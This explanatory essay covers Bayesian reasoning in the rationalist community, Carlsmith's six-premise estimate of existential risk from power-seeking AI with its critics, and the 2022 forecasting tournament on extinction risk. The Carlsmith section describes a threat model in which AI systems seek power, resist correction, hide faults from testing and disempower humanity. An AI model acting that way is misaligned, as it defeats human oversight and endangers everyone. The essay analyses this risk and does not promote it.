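A dry lawn would also have been evidence. It follows only one of the 20 rainy nights but 48 of the 80 dry ones, so it would have lowered the probability of rain to 2%. Averaged over all 100 mornings, the probability of rain after checking the lawn is still 20%. A person therefore cannot expect, before looking, that the evidence will on balance support their view. If they do, they should already have raised their credence. Yudkowsky used this rule to explain Popper's demand that a theory be open to refutation. If a theory's supporters would count every possible result in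 its favour, none of those results is evidence for it.

The rationalists' advice to update in small steps comes from this way of thinking, but it applies only to weak evidence. Yudkowsky describes an experiment with two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 30% red. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one, and 8 are red. Most people put the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag at 70% to 80%. The correct answer is 97%, so they update too little.

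Readers soon applied the method to arguments about other people. The many "embarrassing people" who believe in flying saucers are no evidence against aliens, according to a 2011 post on the economics site Econlib, unless aliens would somehow make such believers less common. The post referred doubtful readers to Yudkowsky's essay. One commenter pointed out that if there are many believers, a reported sighting is more likely to have come from one of them, and so is weaker evidence. As with Jaynes's scientist who warned about a drug, the strength of a report as evidence depends on what listeners think of its source.

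Yudkowsky also made larger claims for the theorem. He wrote that it limits how much anyone can learn from a piece of evidence, much as thermodynamics limits how much work an engine can get from heat, and that the scientific method is a special case of the theorem. The hardest problem is where priors originally come from, and he first answered it with a joke, "Never ask that question". He then wrote seriously that priors are true or false and that people can check them against reality, but this check works only where there are cases to count.

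The essay's jokes helped it spread. In it, Yudkowsky welcomes the reader as an "initiate of the Bayesian Conspiracy", a secret society of scientists he invented. The programming blog Coding Horror recommended the essay in a post titled *An Initiate of the Bayesian Conspiracy*, and a rationalist podcast later took the society's name. Someone who saw these phrases without reading the essay could easily miss the irony.

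### How to score a belief

In a sequel, *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky asks what a person must do to hold a belief properly. He retells a story about a teacher who shows her students a metal plate beside a hot radiator. The side nearest the radiator is cool and the far side is warm, because the teacher turned the plate round before the students came in. The students suggest air currents or odd patterns in the metal. None of them writes that this seems impossible, which would have been the best response.

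Yudkowsky concludes that someone who can explain any result equally well knows nothing about the subject. The story also illustrates Gelman and Shalizi's objection that updating cannot reveal when every listed hypothesis is false. A student who split all her credence between air currents and odd metal would have kept comparing two wrong answers. LessWrong users later treated "noticing you are confused" as a skill in its own right. It is a rough substitute for the checks statisticians run on their models, but it depends on a feeling rather than a set procedure.

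Yudkowsky explains good prediction by comparing probability to a fixed lump of clay that a person must spread over the possible outcomes. Putting more on one outcome leaves less for the rest. He then looks for a scoring rule that rewards honesty. One possible rule gives players points equal to the probability they assigned to the colour that appears. If a light flashes red 60% of the time, and blue and green 20% each, an honest player averages 0.44 points under this rule. A player who always claims to be 100% sure of red averages 0.60, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

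A fair rule should also give the same total whether it scores two predictions separately or together. If someone gives 60% to green on the first flash and then 25% to blue on the second, the probability given to the pair is 15%. The score for 15% should therefore equal the scores for 60% and 25% added together. Apart from a choice of units, the only smooth rule that turns multiplication into addition in this way is the logarithm:

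score = log(probability given to what happened)

This rule also rewards honesty. If an event has probability f and a person reports p, the average score is f log p + (1 − f) log(1 − p), which is highest when p equals f. Scores are never above zero, and they fall sharply when a person is confident and wrong. With base-2 logarithms, a person who gave 50% to what happened loses one point, and a person who gave it 0.1% loses about ten. Someone who declared it impossible loses infinitely many points, which is one reason rationalists avoid claiming complete certainty.

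Yudkowsky scorned numbers that only make a claim sound precise. He wrote that people who say they are "98% certain" usually mean that they feel nearly certain, as if reading a progress bar in their heads. He wanted "98%" to be a claim about calibration, meaning that the speaker would be wrong in about two of a hundred such statements. He mocked Spock in *Star Trek* for giving the crew tiny chances of survival, to several decimal places, when they nearly always survive.

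### The Sequences

LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* says Yudkowsky was frustrated with his mailing lists around 2001. He tried to teach the subscribers to use Bayes' theorem and failed, then withdrew to work on AI safety. When that went more slowly than he had hoped, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought AI safety researchers would need. In 2011 he explained that he had spent years trying to interest people in AI safety before deciding to go back and teach the basics, such as scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel much the same about a harm to thousands as about a harm to millions. He said the Singularity Institute had grown faster since he began teaching them.

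Yudkowsky did most of this teaching on Overcoming Bias, the blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson from November 2006. In early 2009 his posts there became the first material on LessWrong, and some SL4 subscribers joined him. Readers know the posts as the Sequences because he arranged them in themed series. MIRI published them in 2015 as the book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

The Sequences gave readers a way to apply the theorem to their beliefs without doing much arithmetic. One of the best-known posts, *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* (2007), discusses the old question of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Two people may argue over it for hours even though they agree about everything they would observe. Both expect that a recorder in the forest would pick up vibrations and that nobody would have the experience of hearing them. They disagree only about what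 the word "sound" means. Yudkowsky advised readers to ask what each of their beliefs leads them to expect, and to drop any that lead them to expect nothing.

Other posts used the research on bias to show where readers were likely to go wrong. Researchers have since failed to reliably reproduce some psychology findings that were popular at the time, notably that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. The neglect of base rates, which the breast-screening problem demonstrates, has held up much better.

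These habits shaped how members talk. A LessWrong user might give a claim 60% but add that the figure will probably move a lot with further reading. The caveat shows how settled the estimate is, which was missing from Popper's coin example, where "50%" could reflect complete ignorance or a million tosses. Many posts open with an "epistemic status", a line stating how confident the author is and how much work went into the argument. Members offer bets, ask one another what evidence would change their minds, and announce that they have "updated". Yudkowsky encouraged people to look forward to saying "oops", and admitting a mistake is easier when it only means moving from 70% to 40%.

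The vocabulary is an obstacle for newcomers. "I updated on that" means little more than "that changed my mind a bit", though it suggests that the change should be in proportion to the evidence. People who had read the Sequences had also worked through hundreds of pages on evidence, probability and large numbers before they considered the argument about AI, while a newspaper reader meets it without that preparation.

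### Fan fiction, workshops and meetups

Yudkowsky's most successful piece of teaching was a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. Its Harry knows about experiments and cognitive bias and tries to investigate magic scientifically. In LessWrong's 2024 survey, 22% of those who said how they had found the site named the novel, more than named any other route. Even among the 42 who had joined within the past year, 8 named it. *Read the Sequences*, a post for effective altruists, credits the novel and the Sequences with drawing many people into that movement too.

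The second most common route, at 17%, was the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, a regular contributor to LessWrong who started Slate Star Codex in 2013. Alexander writes about medicine, politics and much else, and his audience is larger and less committed. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covers about 6,000 readers of the blog's successor, Astral Codex Ten. Only 13% of those asked called themselves rationalists or LessWrongers without reservation, while 44% chose "sorta" and 44% said no.

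The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which began as an offshoot of MIRI in 2012, taught the ideas in person, running about 60 workshops in its first eight years. One technique was "goal factoring", in which people list what they want from an activity and look for better ways to get each thing. CFAR ran a small randomised trial with 50 participants and reported that people who attended a workshop became less neurotic and more confident in their abilities. The evidence came from questionnaires completed by participants and people close to them, and did not show that anyone reasoned better. At the end of 2016 CFAR announced that it would concentrate on people working to reduce existential risk from AI, which returned its teaching to Yudkowsky's original purpose.

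The 2024 survey had only 279 respondents, down from 3,083 in 2016, and it probably over-represents the most devoted users. Even among them, taking part in person was less common than reading:

| LessWrong users in 2024 | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Had read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 41% |
| Attended LessWrong meetups regularly | 16% |
| Had never attended a LessWrong meetup | 65% |
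| Had completed a full workshop of the CFAR type | 7% |
| Considered themselves part of the AI alignment community | 24% |

LessWrong declined after about 2013 as its leading writers moved to their own blogs and other projects. A new team relaunched it in late 2017, and according to the EA Forum's page *LessWrong*, activity recovered and has remained steady.

Whether the training makes people better calibrated is unclear. The organiser of the surveys scored 80 people who had answered a handful of probability questions in 2023. Each score was the average squared gap between a person's probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The group averaged 0.213. Those who had read nearly all of the Sequences averaged 0.212, and those with more than five years in the community averaged 0.202. The organiser did not think these differences meant much,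 and with so few people and questions they could easily be due to chance.

In the 2024 survey, respondents estimated the number of interconnected rail stations in greater Tokyo and the probability that their answer was within 10% of the truth. On average, they gave themselves a 20% chance. Wikipedia's figure was 882, and none of the roughly 240 respondents came within 10% of it. This looks like overconfidence, but it was only one question, and people could reasonably disagree about which stations to count.

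### Objections from members and readers

Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected to his treatment of frequentists. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* he says frequentist ideas sounded to him like the "mad blasphemy of dreaming Cthulhu", a monster from horror fiction. LessWrong published a summary of a popular history of Bayes' theorem in 2011, and one member showed it to a chat group of mostly computer science students. One person there called Yudkowsky a really good popular writer but accused him of inventing conflicts. Another reader, a graduate student, said most scientists don't much care which school a method belongs to.

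A defender replied that using a mixture of methods does not make a scientist partly Bayesian, just as eating both meat and vegetables does not make a person half a vegetarian. The Bayesian claim is that any method works only to the extent that it imitates Bayesian updating, whatever its user calls it. This position is coherent but hard to test, because a Bayesian can always say that a successful frequentist method was Bayesian underneath, as Yudkowsky did with the man who solved the egg problem.

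Others complained that nobody can follow the rules exactly. Thirty yes-or-no claims can be true or false in more than a billion combinations, and a perfect reasoner would need a probability for each combination. Yudkowsky had written that anyone who approximates the rules does "less than optimal", even when the approximation is necessary. A commenter who worked on predicting what genes do found this criticism odd. He had just presented a method that ignored a possible link between two kinds of evidence because including it would have been too difficult. He pointed out that an imperfect answer is better than a perfect one that nobody can compute.

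The usual defence is that an ideal helps people choose their approximations. No steam engine reaches the theoretical limit on efficiency, but engineers who understand that limit know where their engines waste heat. In the gene example, comparing the shortcut with the full rule shows what the shortcut leaves out, and therefore when the shortcut is likely to fail.

People can become overconfident when they treat reports from the same source as independent evidence. Suppose three friends report the same rumour, and each report is three times as likely if the rumour is true than if it is false. Someone who starts at 50% and treats the reports as independent will reach 96%. If all three friends got the rumour from the same article, their reports count as one piece of evidence, and the right answer is 75%. Members of a close community run this risk when they take one another's agreement as evidence,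 because many of them have read the same essays.

People also worry that the community produces numbers without a sound basis. Yudkowsky shared this concern, and in *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*, a July 2008 post, he advised against making up a number by intuition and then calculating with it as if it were data. This advice is consistent with Jaynes's view that some problems are still too vague for his methods, but it is in tension with a culture in which people expect one another to state their confidence in numbers.

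Supporters of attaching probabilities to beliefs reply that even a rough number is clearer than a word. "Probably" can mean 55% or 95%, and two people who both use it may not notice that they disagree. People who write down their probabilities can also check later whether the things they called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time, at least for events like elections or product launches, which are frequent and have results soon.

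Writers on LessWrong still disagree about Bayesianism. The site's *Bayesianism* page calls the theory "the math of epistemic rationality", meaning the math of forming accurate beliefs. But it also links to Richard Ngo's *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), one of the more highly rated posts on its list, and to Anthony DiGiovanni's 2025 case against "precise Bayesianism", the view that a person should always have one exact credence. The alternative is to give a range, such as 5% to 40%. A range can be a more honest report of what somebody knows, but it is harder to score and gives less guidance about what to do.

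## Carlsmith's calculation of the risk of an AI catastrophe

People who want a probability for an event that has never happened often break it into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work with close ties to effective altruism. In a later post about leaving the organisation, Carlsmith recalled that his team wanted people who didn't trust its staff to be able to follow the reasoning and either accept it or point out a mistake.

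The worry behind the calculation is that a capable AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to gain power, because power would help it reach the goal. If the goal conflicted with what people wanted, the system would also have a reason to resist correction. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with the contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

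Carlsmith considered only catastrophes before 2070, so that many of his readers or their children would live to see whether he was right. He also considered only systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion; make and carry out plans; and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

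### Six premises and their product

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
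| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% for premise 5 applies only if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Because every figure is conditional in this way, Carlsmith can validly multiply them. Each of the five multiplications uses the product rule that Jaynes derived for his robot.

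Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He took the first from forecasts of AI progress by his colleagues and others, and invited readers to substitute their own. He gave premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mostly because collections of specialised tools might do the work without any system that plans. He found premise 3 the hardest to think about. He expected a perfectly safe system to be very difficult to build, but he also expected testing to expose many faults, unless systems often hid them. For premises 4 and 5, he assumed that people would react to early accidents. A trillion dollars is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thought people might well get the problem under control after a disaster of that size.

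Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in a note, but he didn't give new probabilities for the individual premises. Treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the other probabilities unchanged gives 9.9%.

Small changes in the inputs have a large effect on the result. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises it to 12.0%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Probably no one can tell 40% confidence in a claim about the 2060s from 50% confidence. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

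### Where people disagreed

Nate Soares of MIRI thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gave the six premises probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. Most of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's comes from premises 3 and 5, which concern how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people would recover from an early disaster. The two disagreed less about when AI would arrive.

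On recovery, Soares called covid a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had provoked strong reactions. He thought an AI system that killed 50 million people might lead to worldwide bans. Soares agreed that it might, but thought few systems could do that much harm without also being able to kill everyone.

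Historians and engineers could contribute to that argument, which readers would have struggled to identify if Carlsmith had published only his total. Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, review the report and answer the same questions. They put the overall risk at about 1%. They were more inclined than Carlsmith to expect dangerous systems and gave the first three premises higher probabilities than he had, but they gave the last three lower ones. They gave 5% to premise 5, that people would lose control for good, while Carlsmith had given it 40%.

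### How multiplying can mislead

Soares also distrusted the method. Some years earlier, Yudkowsky had named the "multiple-stage fallacy" after seeing people make events look improbable by listing many steps and giving each a moderate probability. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain may put every step near 50%. Six such steps multiply to 1.6% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith had included a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%, but he had deliberately kept his versions consistent. Soares's quick answers came to 77% with three premises and 69% with six, so his estimate changed with the number of steps.

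The main danger in this kind of calculation is treating the steps as independent. Suppose a catastrophe takes five steps, and each is 80% likely if governments and companies handle AI badly but 20% likely if they handle it well. Someone who thinks good and bad handling are equally likely would give each step a 50% probability on its own, and multiplying the five probabilities gives about 3%. The correct answer is about 16%, because the steps tend to happen together. Once the first step has happened, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of bad handling from 50% to 80%, which raises the probability of the next step from 50% to 68%.

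Carlsmith knew that his figures had to be conditional, but it is difficult to imagine a world in which four surprising things have already happened. He told Soares that he had been considering a higher figure for premise 5, because much else may already have gone wrong in a world with a trillion dollars of damage. But he doubted that everything was connected. How soon AI arrives seemed to him largely separate from how hard it is to make safe.

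He also defended breaking claims into steps. In an online discussion of the draft, he argued that when a claim is left undivided, it can be hard to see how many things have to happen for it to be true. For example, the probability that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you is found by multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

One can also arrange the steps so that survival looks unlikely. Soares imagined an argument that humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if some of these conditions weren't met. Critics made the same complaint about his own premises. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the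 forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith had asked how people might avoid a catastrophe instead of how they would reach a state in which one was very unlikely. Lifland thought this might bias the estimates downwards. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post that introduced the report, noted that an estimate of 5% means being 95% confident that there will be no such disaster, which seemed to the commenter like a lot of confidence.

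Adding steps to a calculation can raise the result as well as lower it. Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, gives the example of someone who estimates a 99% chance that humanity will survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. The chance of catastrophe over the century is then 63%, though 99% sounded cautious. Harms was criticising a blogger who had multiplied the probabilities of five steps to reach a risk of 2.6%. The blogger had anticipated this objection and replied that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply when an argument needs several things to be true.

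Some critics have judged Carlsmith's figures with hindsight. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, Yudkowsky mocked the report for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI that acts as an agent. He misdescribed premise 2, which concerns strong incentives to build APS systems, a narrower class than AI that acts as an agent.

### Routes the calculation leaves out

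Carlsmith described his result as a lower bound. AI systems might seize power even if one of his premises were false, for example if researchers built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. He thought such cases added little to the risk. He also left out whole categories of disaster, including people using obedient AI systems to do terrible things. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish extinction through accidents and misuse, such as help with making a biological weapon, from extinction caused by AI systems with goals of their own. Harms adds that people might lose power gradually as machines outcompete them, without any single system taking over.

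People who quote "5%" as the risk from AI are therefore quoting a narrower estimate than they may realise. They also leave out Carlsmith's warning that the number is unstable and his request that readers hold it "very lightly". He came close to breaking Yudkowsky's rule against calculating with made-up numbers, but he told readers where his numbers came from.

He had two more general doubts. He was telling a detailed story about the future, and such stories usually turn out to be wrong. He also mostly discussed AI risk with friends and colleagues, whom he described as heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, but could not say exactly how.

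### The case against using such numbers in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and largely agree with Scott Alexander's defence of estimating such probabilities. They don't mind academics or companies making these estimates, but they object to governments relying on them, because governments owe people a justification for restricting what they may do. A minister who relies on a forecast that lacks good grounds can't provide that justification.

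Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with drivers. Forecasters have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Another way to estimate a risk is to use a tested model. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind this estimate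 much weaker than those about asteroids, and the comparison with the brain doesn't address loss of control.

The remaining way is to trust a forecaster with a good record. But if someone excellent at calling elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it. A record of ordinary forecasts is also weak evidence of skill at predicting rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are equally good except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart by logarithmic score would take about a hundred million forecasts.

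That calculation assumes the questions cover events of every likelihood. A test made up only of rare events would work much faster, since a well-calibrated person who assigns a 1% probability to each of 500 unrelated events has less than a 1% chance of seeing none of them happen. It is harder to establish whether skill at such questions would carry over to forecasts about AI.

Their objection applies more strongly to Carlsmith's premises 3 to 5 than to premise 1. They think forecasts of AI milestones, which bear on premise 1, can be useful because the results arrive soon enough to check. Premises 3 to 5 concern how future machines would behave and how people would respond, and dividing the question into steps did not give Carlsmith cases, a tested model or a record for any of these premises.

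Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high because, as Carlsmith worried, people who already fear AI are more likely to join the communities that make these estimates. They leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, arguing that people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. Even if they are right about who must justify a policy, it does not follow that the risk is small.

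### Replies to the objection

Carlsmith had already answered part of this. People who care about the future have to act, he wrote, and their actions "express 'bets' about it" whether or not they state a forecast. Suppose a measure costs £1 billion and would halve the risk of a disaster whose harm a government values at £1 trillion. The measure is worth the money if the risk is above 0.2%, so a government that accepts these figures and rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were lower. But its decision shows only whether it treats the risk as above or below 0.2%, and most governments would dispute the other figures too. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept Carlsmith's point and still say that a minister needs better grounds for a costly restriction than someone's guess.

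Carlsmith also shared the usual rationalist preference for rough numbers over words. He and Soares could both have called the risk "significant", though Carlsmith meant 5% and Soares more than 70%. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for rough probabilities, which it preferred to words such as "plausible" and "unlikely". Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most people turn a number back into a vague impression, so policymakers get little of the benefit. Both points may be right, because the same number can help specialists find where they disagree and still mislead policymakers.

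Another reply is to give a range, as some writers on LessWrong recommend. In the theory of imprecise probability, a person updates every credence in the range with Bayes' theorem. If the range is 2% to 12%, the £1 billion measure is worthwhile at every figure in it, so nobody has to choose among them. If the measure cost £30 billion, it would be worthwhile only above 6%, and the government would need a further rule, such as preparing for the highest risk in the range or acting only if the measure is worthwhile at every figure. Probability theory doesn't determine which rule to adopt.

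Evidence can widen a range of probabilities. A range of 0.1% to 50%, for example, becomes about 1% to 91% after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The ends of a range can also be as arbitrary as a single guess. Carlsmith tried drawing values at random from a range for each premise. This narrowed the spread of results somewhat, but he noted that it missed some of the ways the premises might be connected.

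Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on a related problem, which is that two identical estimates can deserve different responses if one rests on better evidence. Savage had made a similar point to Popper about the coin. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, saying these would probably make an existential catastrophe more likely.

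A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also thought that a policy meant to suit every estimate should work whether the risk is high or negligible. To rule restrictions out, Narayanan and Kapoor need evidence about what the restrictions would do, which uncertainty about the size of the risk doesn't provide.

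Another commenter pointed out that the probability depends on what people do about the danger. If astronomers were certain that governments would deflect any large asteroid, they could estimate the risk of a strike as near zero, but that would be a poor reason to cancel the deflection programme. Carlsmith's 5% is low partly because he expected people to respond to early accidents. A minister who did less about the danger because of that estimate would undermine one of the reasons it was low. To judge a policy, the minister needs an estimate of the risk with the policy and another without it, and Carlsmith's total doesn't provide either.

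### Later positions

Carlsmith has become more worried. In November 2025, as he left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built by companies such as Anthropic would destroy humanity's entire future. This figure has no deadline, so it isn't directly comparable with his 2021 estimate of the risk by 2070. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that forecasts of this kind could in theory become reliable enough for policy, but that they did not expect this to happen.

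By March 2026 Carlsmith was making a case for action that did not depend on an exact estimate of the risk. He argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if people slow AI down, and that people should therefore build the means to do so. Someone who puts the risk at 2% could accept this as readily as someone who puts it at 60%. People who think such scenarios are silly would not accept it, and Carlsmith said he was not trying to answer them there.

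## The forecasting tournament whose experts did not converge

Carlsmith put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% and Soares put it at about 70%, but neither had a record of similar forecasts that would give an outsider a reason to prefer his number. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had spent decades collecting such records on other subjects. In 2022 he helped run a tournament in which forecasters with good records and specialists in catastrophic risk debated the chance of human extinction. After four months, hardly anyone had changed their mind.

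### Scoring a forecaster

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be no help. Suppose it rains on five days out of ten, and Anna gives rain a 50% chance every day. Her calibration is perfect, but nobody could use her forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella. Ben says 80% on five of the days, and it rains on four of them. He says 20% on the other five, and it rains on one. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts are much more informative. Carl agrees with Ben about which days look wet, but says 100% and 0% instead of 80% and 20%.

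The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, here counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. It reflects both calibration and informativeness, and the organiser of the LessWrong surveys used it.

| Forecaster | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | (10 × 0.5²) / 10 | 0.25 |
| Ben | (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 | 0.16 |
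| Carl | (8 × 0² + 2 × 1²) / 10 | 0.20 |

Carl loses to Ben because he was certain on the two days he got wrong, but he still beats Anna. Like Yudkowsky's logarithmic rule, the Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that it rewards honesty. If an event has probability f and someone reports p, their score is worse on average by (p − f)² than if they had reported f. This penalty is tiny when p and f are both small. Someone who says 1% about a one-in-a-million event loses only 0.0001 points on average, so Brier scores are poor at distinguishing good forecasters of rare events from bad ones.

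Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record means little if the questions are about whether the sun will rise, and that forecasters have to be compared with one another.

Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence agency, with questions about foreign elections, protests and the price of gold. Tetlock called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters", and most of them kept their lead in later years. They tended to revise their forecasts often and in small steps. The project also found that a short course in probability made ordinary volunteers more accurate.

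The rationalists had been recommending these habits for years, mainly on theoretical grounds. The project showed that people can assign probabilities to one-off political events and do much better than chance, but its questions resolved within a year or two. The economist Ezra Karger, who ran the 2022 tournament with Tetlock, says in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%.

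### Why Bayesians expect agreement

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational Bayesians with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence. *Common knowledge* means that each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Their rationality must also be common knowledge.

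Suppose two doctors each start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a patient has an infection. One sees a test result that is four times as likely if the patient is infected, and moves to 80%. The other sees an independent result that is twice as likely if the patient is not infected, and moves to 33%. When they exchange figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, because each knows where the other started. Both then calculate odds of 4 to 2, or 67%. The shared answer can also fall outside the range of their separate figures. If both had reached 80% from independent results, they would have moved to 94% after the exchange.

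Hanson often discussed the theorem on Overcoming Bias, and many rationalists concluded that honest disagreement should shrink as people talk. When it doesn't, they suspect someone is being stubborn.

But the theorem's conditions are demanding. The shared prior has to cover everything relevant, including how other people form their opinions. Jaynes's two listeners both began at 50% on whether the drug was dangerous, but they had different views of the scientist, so the theorem didn't apply and the warning moved their estimates apart. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and adds that making people's honest estimates common knowledge can be difficult.

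### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock and Karger had the idea for the tournament during the covid pandemic, when they looked for a large survey of long-term risks and couldn't find one. The figures people usually quoted were the opinions of one philosopher, Toby Ord, from a table in his book *The Precipice*.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, so that people who disagreed would at least be disagreeing about the same thing. The tournament had four stages:

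1. Participants made their forecasts privately.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers combined these into mixed teams, which debated and revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

A bonus for being right about the year 2100 would not motivate forecasters. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), which Tetlock wrote with colleagues before the tournament, proposes *reciprocal scoring* instead. Participants predict what other forecasters will say and earn more the closer they come. Karger describes an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-range questions. Those paid for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as those paid for predicting events, and both groups did better than people with no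 incentive.

The organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions and ordinary bonuses, payable in 2024 and 2030, for the short-range ones. They also gave cash prizes to people whose teammates found their arguments most useful. But the main estimates of extinction risk came from a separate question about each participant's own belief, and Karger says that question carried no bonus.

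The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar published the final median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
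| AI extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In their first, private forecasts of extinction by 2100, the AI experts gave a median of 6% and the superforecasters 0.5%. By the end, the gap had narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, only because the experts lowered their forecasts. The superforecasters lowered theirs too, which moved them further from the experts, whose final median was still about eight times as high. Karger doubts that persuasion explains the experts' change, since there was plenty of AI news that summer.

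Estimates also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. Among superforecasters who gave a probability above zero for human extinction from AI by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

A survey of the public raised a further doubt about such small numbers. When the organisers asked for percentages, the median answer for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the figures for the two groups in the tournament. They then showed the same people the odds of some rare events and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. Some people seem to have picked the smallest number shown, because when the organisers removed the lowest examples, several respondents chose the new lowest figure. Nobody has repeated this test on the experts or superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities and may be harder to sway.

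### A second attempt with fewer people

Some participants complained that the tournament had given them little chance to argue properly. They wrote to strangers in comment threads, and one recalled that feedback could take more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the subject. Karger, who followed the discussions, thought that some were excellent and that others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. Experts repeatedly cited Ord's figures, and superforecasters responded by asking why anyone should trust one philosopher.

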